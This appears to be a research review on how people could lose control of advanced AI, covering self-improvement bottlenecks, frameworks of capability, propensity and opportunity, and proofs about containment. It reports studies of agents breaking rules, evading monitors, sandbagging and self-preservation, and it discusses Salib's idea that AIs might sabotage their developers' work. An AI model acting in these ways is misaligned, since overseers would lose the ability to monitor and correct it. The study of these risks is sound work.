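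Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, compared staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between research labor and computing. A value above 1 means that the two can largely replace each other.

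Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. They counted experiments near the size of the best models instead of raw computing power, because experiments have to grow with the best models to keep teaching researchers about them. The elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of extra thinking can replace an experiment. Under this assumption, AI researchers would soon run out of chips, and progress could accelerate without limit only if ideas got easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

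The same data therefore support opposite forecasts, and they consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio of research to training was constant, getting it wrong would not affect the results, because the method relies on changes over time. But if the ratio rose as the companies grew, both results could be off. The second is especially vulnerable because it practically assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

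Data could run short as well. Forethought replies that software progress, by definition, means getting the same capability from less data as well as less computing power. That answers the concern only if the progress comes from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most supposed improvements in algorithms are improvements in the data, some of which companies buy at great expense.

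Over several years, better AI could also bring in money for more chips and data, which would loosen these limits. This loop is slower than the software one and depends on politics. For example, local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving systems, adds that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and that the cost of checking results may rise.

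Faster algorithmic progress might not make AI much better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. An AI that improved in this way might become far better than human programmers while still learning slowly in unfamiliar situations.

### Luuk's speed limit

Luuk (2026), a researcher at Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that intelligence mostly helps people choose what to test and doesn't shorten the tests themselves. This claim is part of his wider argument about the conditions for a fast catastrophe.

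Picture a searcher facing a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* are productive. With probability *q* the searcher picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. (Luuk calls this probability β, but it has nothing to do with the β above.) Then:

chance of a productive pick = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

If 5% of the hypotheses are productive, an ordinary searcher with *q* = 0.1 picks a productive one 14.5% of the time, and a superintelligent searcher with *q* = 0.9 does so 90.5% of the time. The superintelligent searcher is therefore about 6.2 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its advantage grows towards an upper limit of nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

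Luuk then simulated searches in which some discoveries could be tested only after others had been made. In the versions below, nine in ten candidates were certain to fail. A test took one unit of time in the digital domain and 100 in the physical one, and some versions added ten steps that needed slow authorisation. The table shows the average time to make all the discoveries within reach.

| Domain | Ordinary searcher | Superintelligent searcher | Speed-up |
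|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Intelligence gives nearly the same advantage in both domains, but the superintelligent searcher in the physical world takes over ten times as long as the ordinary one in the digital world. Slower tests explain most of this, though Luuk also made the physical problems more complex. Authorisation adds similar amounts of time for the two digital searchers, 41 and 56 units, but it slows the superintelligent one nearly fivefold because its search is otherwise so short.

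The assumption that each test has a fixed cost is the weakest part of the argument, and Luuk himself calls it the strongest assumption. A better researcher also finds better ways to test, such as an assay that checks many compounds at once or a theory that makes some experiments unnecessary. Luuk answers that people must first develop and validate any new method at the old speed. That is true, but they do this only once, and every later test benefits. If the searcher in the worked case also halved the cost of testing, its advantage would double from 6.2 to 12.5.

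AI research offers plenty of room to reduce the compute each useful experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can learn about a large model from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. An AI system that was better than people at drawing conclusions from small experiments would lower this compute requirement, which Luuk holds fixed.

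The ninefold ceiling also depends on setting the ordinary searcher at 0.1. At 0.009 the ceiling would be a hundredfold, and Luuk doesn't measure where human scientists fall. His simulation also leaves out the feedback loop, because no discovery makes the searcher better at choosing or the tests cheaper. Luuk argues that it contains a small version of the loop, since a discovery makes new hypotheses available, but the simulation still compares two fixed levels of intelligence and so cannot show whether intelligence would keep rising. Its point about the physical world is stronger, because a new drug would still need trials on people even if software improved very quickly. Luuk accepts that purely digital work could go much faster.

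### Would an AI build its own successor?

All these models assume that a system able to build a better one would do so. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts it. People worry about advanced AI because they don't know how to give it the goals they intend, and because a system with other goals would have reasons to seize resources and resist shutdown. Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI considering a more capable successor would face the same danger. (He notes that an AI needn't literally feel fear for this to work, as long as it acts as if it did.)

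An AI couldn't easily copy its own goals into a successor, because its learned goals are scattered across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read. Training the successor on the same rewards might give it a different goal, because training rewards a result, and a system may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied that result. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were useless.

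Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities. Understanding the danger is easiest, since most people can do it. Improving on the best existing AI is harder, and aligning the improved AI (giving it the intended goals) is hardest. If AI gains the abilities in that order, the first AI able to improve itself will understand the risk but be unable to remove it, so it will wait. Salib therefore expects progress to level off for a time at roughly human ability, provided AI systems make the decision.

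Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a related result with an economic model in which the more powerful agent can take everything from the weaker. In the model, an AI that wants only to make paperclips could create a specialist in gaining power, but it never switches the specialist on because the specialist would keep the resources and no paperclips would get made. Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by creating separate specialists, and he accepts that the result may not hold for an AI that can improve itself while keeping its original goals. Salib calls Gans's assumptions debatable.

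Gans's model is also much less reassuring than Salib's about the speed of research. The paperclip AI in Gans's model switches on AI systems that specialise in research, because they cannot take its resources. The research loop could run at full speed as long as nobody built power-seeking systems.

Both arguments leave out the people who currently run the process. A company that wants a better model can train one whether or not the existing model would have chosen to, and it can retrain a model that refuses to help. OpenAI needed only a brief prompt to have one of its models carry out much of another's training. Salib's argument is about systems that pursue their own goals and could improve themselves unaided, so this example doesn't refute it, but it does show how little the preferences of today's models slow the process. Competition makes the problem worse, since a developer that respected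 its model's refusal could lose to one that did not.

Salib sees this difficulty and suggests that AI systems might cooperate to stop people from building more powerful ones, by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. But systems that sabotaged their developers' work would already be out of control, even if they aimed to prevent something worse.

An AI might also solve alignment itself. It would then have no reason to delay building successors, and it would align them with its own goals, which might differ from ours. Salib thinks people would have a fair chance of solving the problem first, because it should be about as hard for a human-level AI as for us. That seems optimistic if thousands of copies of the AI can work on it. His argument is a reason to think some systems might hesitate, but not that the whole process would stop.

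### Fast progress and lost control

The growth equation describes how quickly software improves, but it doesn't measure whether anyone can still stop it. Even when progress is slow, a laboratory can lose control over several years if its staff keep approving models they no longer understand.

The speed of AI progress is not a reliable warning of a runaway loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is above 1 when each improvement leads to more improvement in the next round and below 1 when it leads to less. The number can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast while it is still below 1. It can also exceed 1 for the industry even if it is below 1 at every company, because companies benefit from each other's discoveries. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models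 about twice as fast as before is compatible with a number above or below 1.

Still, rapid progress makes AI harder to control. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden jumps in ability leave less time to put safeguards in place. A company could insist that people test every new model before it helps to build the next, however fast the research goes. But because AI has not taken over that review, it limits the speed of the whole process, and competitors that skip it could go faster.

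## Which conditions would have to hold together for people to lose control?

However fast AI improves, people lose control of it only if several other conditions also hold. A system able to outwit its operators may have no tendency to do so, or may lack access to anything important. Researchers have drawn up several lists of these conditions, which overlap considerably but differ on which conditions are essential and on how much depends on the organisation around the AI system.

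### Ability, propensity and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for severe, active loss of control. An AI system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity, or tendency, to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has, or can get, the opportunity to do so. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), named only the capabilities and their use against control as key requirements. Opportunity is a useful addition because it is the condition people can change most directly, by deciding where to install a system and what to connect it to.

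Experts don't agree on which capabilities would be enough for people to lose control of an AI system. Bengio and colleagues list seven candidates: carrying out long plans, deceiving people, inferring what people believe, recognising its own situation (including that it is being tested), evading oversight, persuading people, and copying itself to other computers. A system would have to combine several of these in the right order, over a long period and outside the laboratory. A good score on one is therefore weak evidence that a system could combine them in this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that such scores depend on the model, tools, environment and budget the testers used.

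A harmful propensity could arise in two ways. Someone might tell the system to escape control, out of malice or because they think AI should be free of restrictions. Researchers more often worry that a system will be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what people intended, like the agent that kept collecting keys it had no use for. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, also treats capability and propensity as separate requirements.

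Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach from them and what it has permission to do. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes similar conditions using a theory from criminology, in which an offence needs a motivated actor, a suitable target and an accessible setting. Each can have its own protector. For an AI agent, the "handler" monitors and instructs it, the "guardian" protects the target (a stored password, for example), and the "place manager" runs the environment in which it works. The theory deliberately leaves open where the motive comes from. This makes it practical for defenders, since a guardian can protect a password without knowing why an agent is trying to use it.

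*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at the Chinese company Tencent, tested directly whether such conditions have to coincide. The researchers gave five AI models ordinary jobs in a simulated workplace, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release. They independently varied three conditions: whether the agent was under time pressure, whether the software that summarises its long history kept the task but left out what the agent must not do, and whether the agent was able to take a forbidden action, such as deleting messages or publishing after a stop signal. The agent always had a permitted way to do the job.

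Agents rarely or never broke the rules when only the rules were missing or only a forbidden action was available. When both conditions held, they broke the rules in 55% of runs, and in 62% of runs across ten further kinds of work. Restoring the rules while leaving the forbidden action available reduced the violation rate to zero.

Part of this result follows from the set-up, since an agent can't take a forbidden action that isn't available. It is more informative that agents with the same opportunity behaved well when they could see the rules. The agents that broke the rules had no hostile goal. They were trying to do their assigned job but had lost the sentence that stated its limits. Ying and colleagues use "loss of control" for any unauthorised effect outside the agent, however small, so most of these cases would only be deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale. Still, the cases show that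 a harmful propensity can come from a badly written summary.

### Luuk's chain

Luuk gives a longer list of conditions, specifically for a fast catastrophe. "Fast" here means minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" means months to years.

- **T1:** A superintelligent agent exists.
- **T2:** It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe (T2a), or it does not (T2b).
- **T3:** If it does not, it acquires the missing knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
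- **T4:** It turns this knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe, quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- **T5:** Knowledge and control together make it competent to cause the catastrophe.
- **T6:** It misuses that competence quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

A fast catastrophe follows if this whole combination holds:

T1 and (T2a or (T2b and T3a)) and T4a and T5 and T6a

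T5 adds little, because Luuk assumes that competence follows at once from sufficient knowledge and control. Luuk sets aside T6, the alignment problem, and asks how quickly things could go wrong if the agent does misuse its power. That leaves T3 and T4 as the main points of dispute, and Luuk's three routes to catastrophe depend on them in different ways.

On the route that Luuk calls a disaster waiting to happen, something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists behind a narrow authorisation barrier, and the agent knows enough to use it. This route depends on whether the agent can get past the barrier quickly (T4a). The digital route also requires the agent to learn quickly what it doesn't yet know (T3a). Luuk accepts that an agent could do both quickly if it can run its tests at computer speed and needs no independent approval. The remaining route requires the agent to invent a new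 physical technology. Luuk expects this route to fail at T3a because physical experiments take so long.

To block T4a, Luuk recommends requiring approval by several people, physical keys and other barriers that one compromised employee or password cannot open. One objection is that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw, and a superintelligence would find it. Luuk replies that the agent would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before anyone could respond. Whether it could do so depends on the system. The reply is fair, but it means that T4 depends on the defenses of a great many separate institutions, and an agent may need to breach only the weakest one. Luuk also concedes that these barriers don't help if an agent gets around them before anyone reacts and immediately uses the control it gains.

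Luuk presents the chain as sufficient for catastrophe but not necessary, so breaking a link blocks this path but leaves others open. For example, an experiment could set off an unintended runaway process, or an agent could take months over T3 or T4 and cause the same damage later.

Superintelligence isn't necessary either, as Luuk's own formula for competence makes clear:

competence = (I × K × C) + (K × C) + C

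I, K and C stand for intelligence, knowledge and control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with no intelligence but full knowledge and control scores 2 out of 3. A superintelligent, fully informed agent with a tenth of the control scores 0.3. Luuk chose the formula to express the view that control matters most, so these scores can't prove that view. A more persuasive argument is that leaders of ordinary ability have done enormous harm after inheriting command of an autocratic state.

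The links can also occur in a different order. The chain puts knowledge before control, but an agent that breaks into a company's files gains control first and uses it to get knowledge. People may also lose control before the chain ends. If an agent can cause a catastrophe and nobody can take that power away, people have lost control at T4, even if the agent never misuses it.

### Measuring the conditions

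Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure the conditions and check whether the measurements predict anything. The team, most of them at Tsinghua University, also started from theories of crime. Their three factors resemble the "means, motive and opportunity" that METR uses, except that they replace opportunity with the ability to evade monitoring. They divide the factors into 13 aspects:

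- **Misaligned motive:** curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety).
- **Harm-enabling capability:** autonomy, skill at cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.
- **Monitoring evasion:** situational awareness, sandbagging (hiding abilities during tests), deception, persuasion, and sabotage of the monitoring itself.

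A set of 29 tasks measures these aspects on a scale from 0 to 1. One test of self-preservation uses dilemmas that a model answers the same way every time. The researchers then add that this answer would threaten the model's survival, and count how often the model switches. To measure sandbagging, they ask for hazardous knowledge twice, describing the situation once as a monitored evaluation and once as unmonitored use. They then measure how much worse the model does when it appears to be monitored.

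Huang and colleagues average the aspects within each factor and multiply the three results:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Multiplying the scores for motive, capability and evasion reflects the idea that all three have to be present. A model that scores 0.9 on motive, 0.9 on capability and 0.1 on evasion gets about 0.08. A model that scores 0.45 on all three gets about 0.09, even though its average score is much lower.

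The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider too low for loss of control. But each score is a product of fractions, so even a model with 0.55 on every factor would get only 0.17. The separate scores are more informative. The models averaged 0.71 on situational awareness but only 0.18 on sandbagging and 0.21 on sabotage, so they were much less inclined or able to act against monitoring than to recognise it. When three models from Alibaba's Qwen family reasoned at length before answering, their motive scores rose by 18% to 33%. Capability alone didn't determine the risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in the later tests, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its greater tendency to evade monitoring.

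Those later tests covered 400 cases in sealed environments, with 20 variants of each of 20 scenarios. Depending on the scenario, agents could alter AI models without authorisation, attack rival agents, pursue hidden aims or conspire with one another. For example, an agent that was short of memory on a shared computer could shut down a competing program and describe this to the monitor as routine. Huang and colleagues counted a case as a failure only if the agent did the harmful thing and the monitor, an older AI model, GPT-4.1, missed it.

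Across the 13 models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate (1 would be a perfect correlation). Across individual pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 70% of the variation between models but only about a third between pairs. The 0.84 correlation is also imprecise because it is based on just 13 models. A standard calculation gives it a 95% confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.95.

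Quick tests of separate traits would be valuable if they could predict how an agent behaves over a long task. But Huang and colleagues' test of this idea was rather easy, because they built the scenarios from the same aspects that they score. Each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one kind of evasion from their list, and they calculate the score for each pair from those three aspects. To some extent, they are predicting sabotage in one test from sabotage in another. A harder test would use failures designed by other people who hadn't seen the list.

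The scenarios also give the agents some of their motive for misbehaving. In one case, the instructions told an agent to store malicious code in a hidden folder before deleting the original. Complying was dangerous, but the agent was following a harmful order and had not developed a hidden aim of its own. In every scenario, a failure ended with a monitor missing something. The tests stopped there, so they don't measure whether people could regain control, and being unable to do so is what makes loss of control so serious. Huang and colleagues accept that they need more realistic simulations, and point out that waiting for a real case would be too late.

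The models are also several versions out of date. The newest American ones were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the scores cannot show how close the systems of December 2026 come to meeting the conditions. A high correlation doesn't prove that the factors should be multiplied either, since adding them might have predicted the failures about as well. The averages within each factor are also questionable. Sycophancy, one of the two highest motive scores for most models, counts as much as self-preservation, even though a model that flatters people isn't obviously closer to escaping their control.

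An experiment on a single model provides better evidence because it changed the conditions instead of just observing them. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B against the three motives on which it had scored badly, and the share of cases in which it did harm undetected fell from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which tricks to expect, without retraining the model, reduced the share to 30%. With both measures, it was still 22%. So the motives and the monitoring both matter, at least in these scenarios.

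### Why one formula doesn't cover every case

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe five dimensions of an AI system that could act against people on its own. These are its capability, its autonomy (how far it chooses and carries out steps without approval), its access to the outside world, its persistence (how long its activity continues), and its strategic competence (how well it anticipates resistance and adapts to it). They add two more factors, misalignment and weak safeguards, and write the risk as:

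risk from autonomous misalignment = f(C, A, X, P, S, M, W)

The letters stand for those seven factors, in the same order. Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately leave the function *f* unspecified, and they warn against multiplying such factors as if one formula applied to every case. Multiplying them would make the total risk zero whenever any one factor was zero. But a system with hardly any autonomy can help a person who wants to do harm, a single brief action can do lasting damage without persistence, and a mistake can be disastrous without any strategy behind it.

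A formula that multiplies the conditions together fits passive loss of control even less well. Sienicki and Sienicki consider this form permanent once people have no realistic way to take their decisions back from AI, which can happen without the system ever evading a monitor. Huang and colleagues' formula would give such a system a score of zero if it could not evade monitors, however much people had come to depend on it.

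The warning is right, but because Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify *f*, no experiment could show that they have it wrong. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, made a prediction that could have failed. A formula is probably best used for one route to losing control at a time, with the route stated.

| Framework | What the system can do | Why it acts against control | What its surroundings contribute | How the conditions combine |
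|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Plan, deceive, evade oversight, copy itself | Human instruction or misaligned goals | Critical uses, access, permissions | All three needed for severe, active loss of control |
| *Deviant Machines* | Not a separate condition | A motive, whatever its source | A suitable target in an accessible setting | All needed for an offence |
| Ying and colleagues | Carry out a long task | Missing rules | A forbidden action within reach | Both needed for frequent violations |
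| Luuk | Reason, acquire knowledge, gain control | Misuse, which he assumes | Weak barriers between knowledge and control | Sufficient for a fast catastrophe, not necessary |
| Huang and colleagues | Act autonomously, attack computers, assist with weapons | Five misaligned motives | Monitoring that the system can evade | Product of three averages |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Act capably, persistently and strategically | Misalignment, on the autonomous route | Autonomy, access and weak safeguards | Depends on the route |

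The frameworks differ most in how they treat the system around a model. Huang and colleagues do not score access or permissions, because they gave the agents whatever tools each scenario required. Their score therefore describes only the model and is a poor guide to any particular deployment. By contrast, Bollinger and colleagues consider the whole system around the model decisive, and Stix and colleagues see the danger in combining advanced capabilities with use in critical sectors.

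### The organisation around the system

Engineers in safety-critical industries have long studied how organisations lose control of complicated equipment. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of the engineers' methods to AI. The method describes any supervised system as a loop in which a controller sends commands, a process responds, and sensors report the result. An accident can occur even when every part works as designed, for instance if a correct command arrives too late.

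Barrett and colleagues try the method on a hypothetical national intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chat conversations and flag possible bomb threats. In the loop, the agency's staff are the controllers, and the agent is part of the process they have to control. Things can go wrong if the staff fail to intervene when they should, intervene when they shouldn't, intervene at the wrong time, or end an intervention too late or too early. Many of the causes on Barrett and colleagues' general list applied to this agency. The case is useful because nothing in it requires a superintelligence.

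The agent's permissions determine how much a mistake matters. If the agent can only add names to a list, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. If it can also suspend accounts or send out the police, it can act on the same mistake before anyone has read the conversation. But restricting the agent's direct actions may not be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system that produces only text still has influence if people rely on it, and that its output may feed into another system with wider permissions. The agency would have to trace where each flag goes and what it leads to.

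Even a competent supervisor can lose control of an agent that handles messages much faster than people can check them. The staff can't wait for a problem to appear before they react, so they have to predict what the agent will do. Barrett and colleagues doubt that people can do this well for a complex, fast system. The agency could make the agent wait for approval, but it would then lose some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

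Dependence on AI is different, because staff may know they should switch off a faulty agent, and have a working off switch, but still not use it. The agent only has to be useful for this to happen. Suppose the agency has let go the analysts who used to read the chats. Switching off the agent would now mean missing real threats. Barrett and colleagues add political and psychological reasons for delay: powerful people may have invested in the system, and managers who staked their reputations on it may be slow to admit that it has failed.

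Competition gives organisations a reason to accept all these risks. Bengio and colleagues note that deployers who expect a lasting advantage from moving early may spend less on safeguards, or grant wider permissions, than they otherwise would. Safeguards can also erode after a few years without an accident. A government or company may conclude that a rule was unnecessary and drop it to keep up with its rivals, even though the rule, or just luck, may have prevented accidents. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that conflicts not fought between great powers have a similar effect, because governments at war are more likely to deploy unreliable AI and give it dangerous access, at a time when problems are harder to detect and fix. This hypothesis is plausible but unconfirmed.

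Finally, the staff can only control the agent as well as they understand it. They will guard it too lightly if they underestimate its abilities, and trust it with work it can't do if they overestimate them. Their understanding may also be out of date, because the supplier has updated the model or because people who make threats have changed their slang. A deceptive agent could also deliberately distort their understanding. Barrett and colleagues describe an especially awkward possibility, in which the agent manipulates the check on who is giving orders and treats a genuine command as coming from an impostor.

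Limited understanding doesn't rule out control altogether. A chief executive uses layers of management to control an organisation of thousands of people, who collectively know far more than any one person could. Barrett and colleagues use this comparison to argue that their method might extend to very capable AI, but they admit that an AI system may differ greatly from a company in its speed and in the scale on which it can deceive. They also leave self-improving systems for later work. The comparison is weakest for these systems because a company's staff changes gradually, whereas in a laboratory where AI builds the next model, people's understanding of the system could become outdated with every new version.

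These weaknesses can build up for years without causing an accident. A rule becomes too vague to apply, nobody checks a log any more, and the people who understood the system leave. Then an ordinary event exposes several weaknesses at once. Barrett and colleagues, following the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, warn that investigators tend to fix whatever set off the accident and leave the organisation unchanged. They recommend regular audits and a review of every significant change, partly because a lack of audits is one of the few warning signs that appear before control fails.

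## Does the need for several conditions make loss of control unlikely?

Some writers think lists of conditions are irrelevant because nobody could control a sufficiently capable AI, however carefully people deployed it. Others infer that loss of control is improbable because many things would have to go wrong. Both views rest on claims about logic and probability, which anyone can check without knowing much about a particular AI system.

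### Proofs that control is impossible

The best-known proof comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021. It builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can always answer correctly. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) summarizes the reasoning. Suppose an infallible predictor existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, runs forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops otherwise. Either prediction would be wrong, so the predictor can't exist.

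Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result from whether a program stops to whether it does harm. They construct a program that runs any given program T in isolation and harms people once T has finished, so it does harm exactly when T stops. A checker that could tell, for every program, whether it would harm people could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. Since a superintelligence could presumably run any program, they conclude that nobody can contain it.

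They also cite Rice's theorem, which covers much more than harm. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. They add that people may therefore be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, gathers evidence from thirteen fields, including economics and astronomy, and adds a paradox: if someone orders an AI to "Disobey!", it violates the order whatever it does. He also argues that control and safety conflict. In a self-driving car, for example, the passenger decides less as the car uses more of its own judgement. If the passenger tells it to stop, a car under "explicit" control brakes in the middle of the highway, while one under "implicit" control pulls over onto the shoulder. Under "aligned" control, the car infers that the passenger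 probably needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under "delegated" control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good.

The paradox is weak evidence. A soldier can't obey the order "Disobey!" either, but the army can still dismiss the soldier. Likewise, a machine could fail to follow a contradictory order and still have a working off switch. The trade-off is more serious, but it only rules out having both complete control and complete safety. Yampolskiy himself accepts that a system with some autonomy could be very beneficial and present only a limited risk.

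### Checking one system instead of all of them

The theorems rule out a checker that is right about every program, but *What AI Cannot Solve* notes that these limits "do not make every individual instance unsolvable". Many programs are still easy to check, such as one that prints a single word and ends.

Alfonseca and colleagues also set a demanding standard for containment. A control strategy has to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act in all other cases. A strategy that blocks every program not proven harmless would meet the first requirement, but it would also block many useful programs. Physical confinement doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do, since a program on a computer with no network connection can't send copies of itself over the internet. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would give up the enormous benefits of superintelligence.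 People could choose to give up those benefits, so the objection doesn't show that confinement is impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works this out for a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that since the eighteenth century. Any gatekeeper can refuse to run the program, even though none can certify it today.

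Pérez-Acle proves that watching a program can catch every breach of a simple prohibition, but no set of checkable rules can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. Watching is of limited use if the first breach does irreversible damage. He also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for an AI system trying to get past its gatekeeper, which might write exactly those programs.

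Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI from parts already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. They would also make the system always stop after a limited number of steps, so that every possible input could, in principle, be tested. But a system that reads 300 bits has more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Another option, which needs less computation, is to have a second program check each output and replace any that fails with a harmless one. This requires a precise definition of an acceptable output, which is hard to write for most of what people ask AI to do. Melo and colleagues also warn that an agent running in a loop can lose the safety guarantee even if every step has it.

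People might not need to understand a safety proof to rely on it. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes having a powerful AI find the proof and a simple program, a few hundred lines long, check it. People would have to understand only the checker and the rule that the system is proved to follow. Finding such proofs looks more feasible now that AI systems have produced computer-checked proofs of famous theorems. Stating the rule remains hard, except for narrow requirements.

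Self-improvement is the hardest case. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. But no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. AI systems face a similar limit when they build successors, since *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no general procedure can decide whether a proposed successor is a strict improvement.

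Again, these results are about all possible systems. People could still check each new version before it runs, and reject any they can't check. A certificate for one version doesn't carry over to the next, so the process needs to stop between versions.

Yampolskiy concedes that designers don't have to deal with an arbitrary AI and could, in theory, design a safe one, but he doubts that they will. A leading AI conference drew about 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, so he gives safety-minded researchers a 1% chance of building the first general AI. If they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance rises to about 9%, which still leaves a 91% chance that the first general AI won't have been designed to be safe from the start.

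Conference attendance is weak evidence of how a company builds its models, and an AI made by other researchers isn't a random program. More importantly, the argument now depends on how people choose to build AI, so it is no longer a proof of impossibility, and capability alone isn't enough.

Yampolskiy has another argument that doesn't depend on the halting problem. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down one of his interviews into premises, reports that he compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that developers would have to keep the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after an existential failure. He is right to worry about time, because a 1% chance of irreversible failure each year adds up to 63% over a century. But safeguards can improve, and most bugs don't cause irreversible failures, so we need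 evidence on how large the yearly risk is and whether it falls.

### Carlsmith's six premises

If capability isn't enough, the other conditions matter, and it is natural to ask how likely they are to hold together. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put numbers on them. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. He estimated how likely each of six premises was to hold by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones did:

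| Premise | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
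| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The running products show that he thought a disaster people recover from was more likely than a permanent one. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. He expected smaller failures to give warning before damage reached that level, and thought people might still stop it from spreading afterward, but considered this far from certain. People have shown restraint with technology before. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several nuclear accidents, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

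In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. His original estimate was only 5% in large part because he was unsure whether anyone would be able to build such systems, or want to, by 2070. If those first two premises were certain and his other estimates stayed the same, the total would be about 10%.

More recent estimates can be higher, even for a much shorter period. Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at over 10%, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement. His figure is for extinction, while Carlsmith's includes futures in which people survive without power, so the two aren't directly comparable.

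### When multiplication misleads

Yudkowsky calls this kind of calculation the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the overall chance about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

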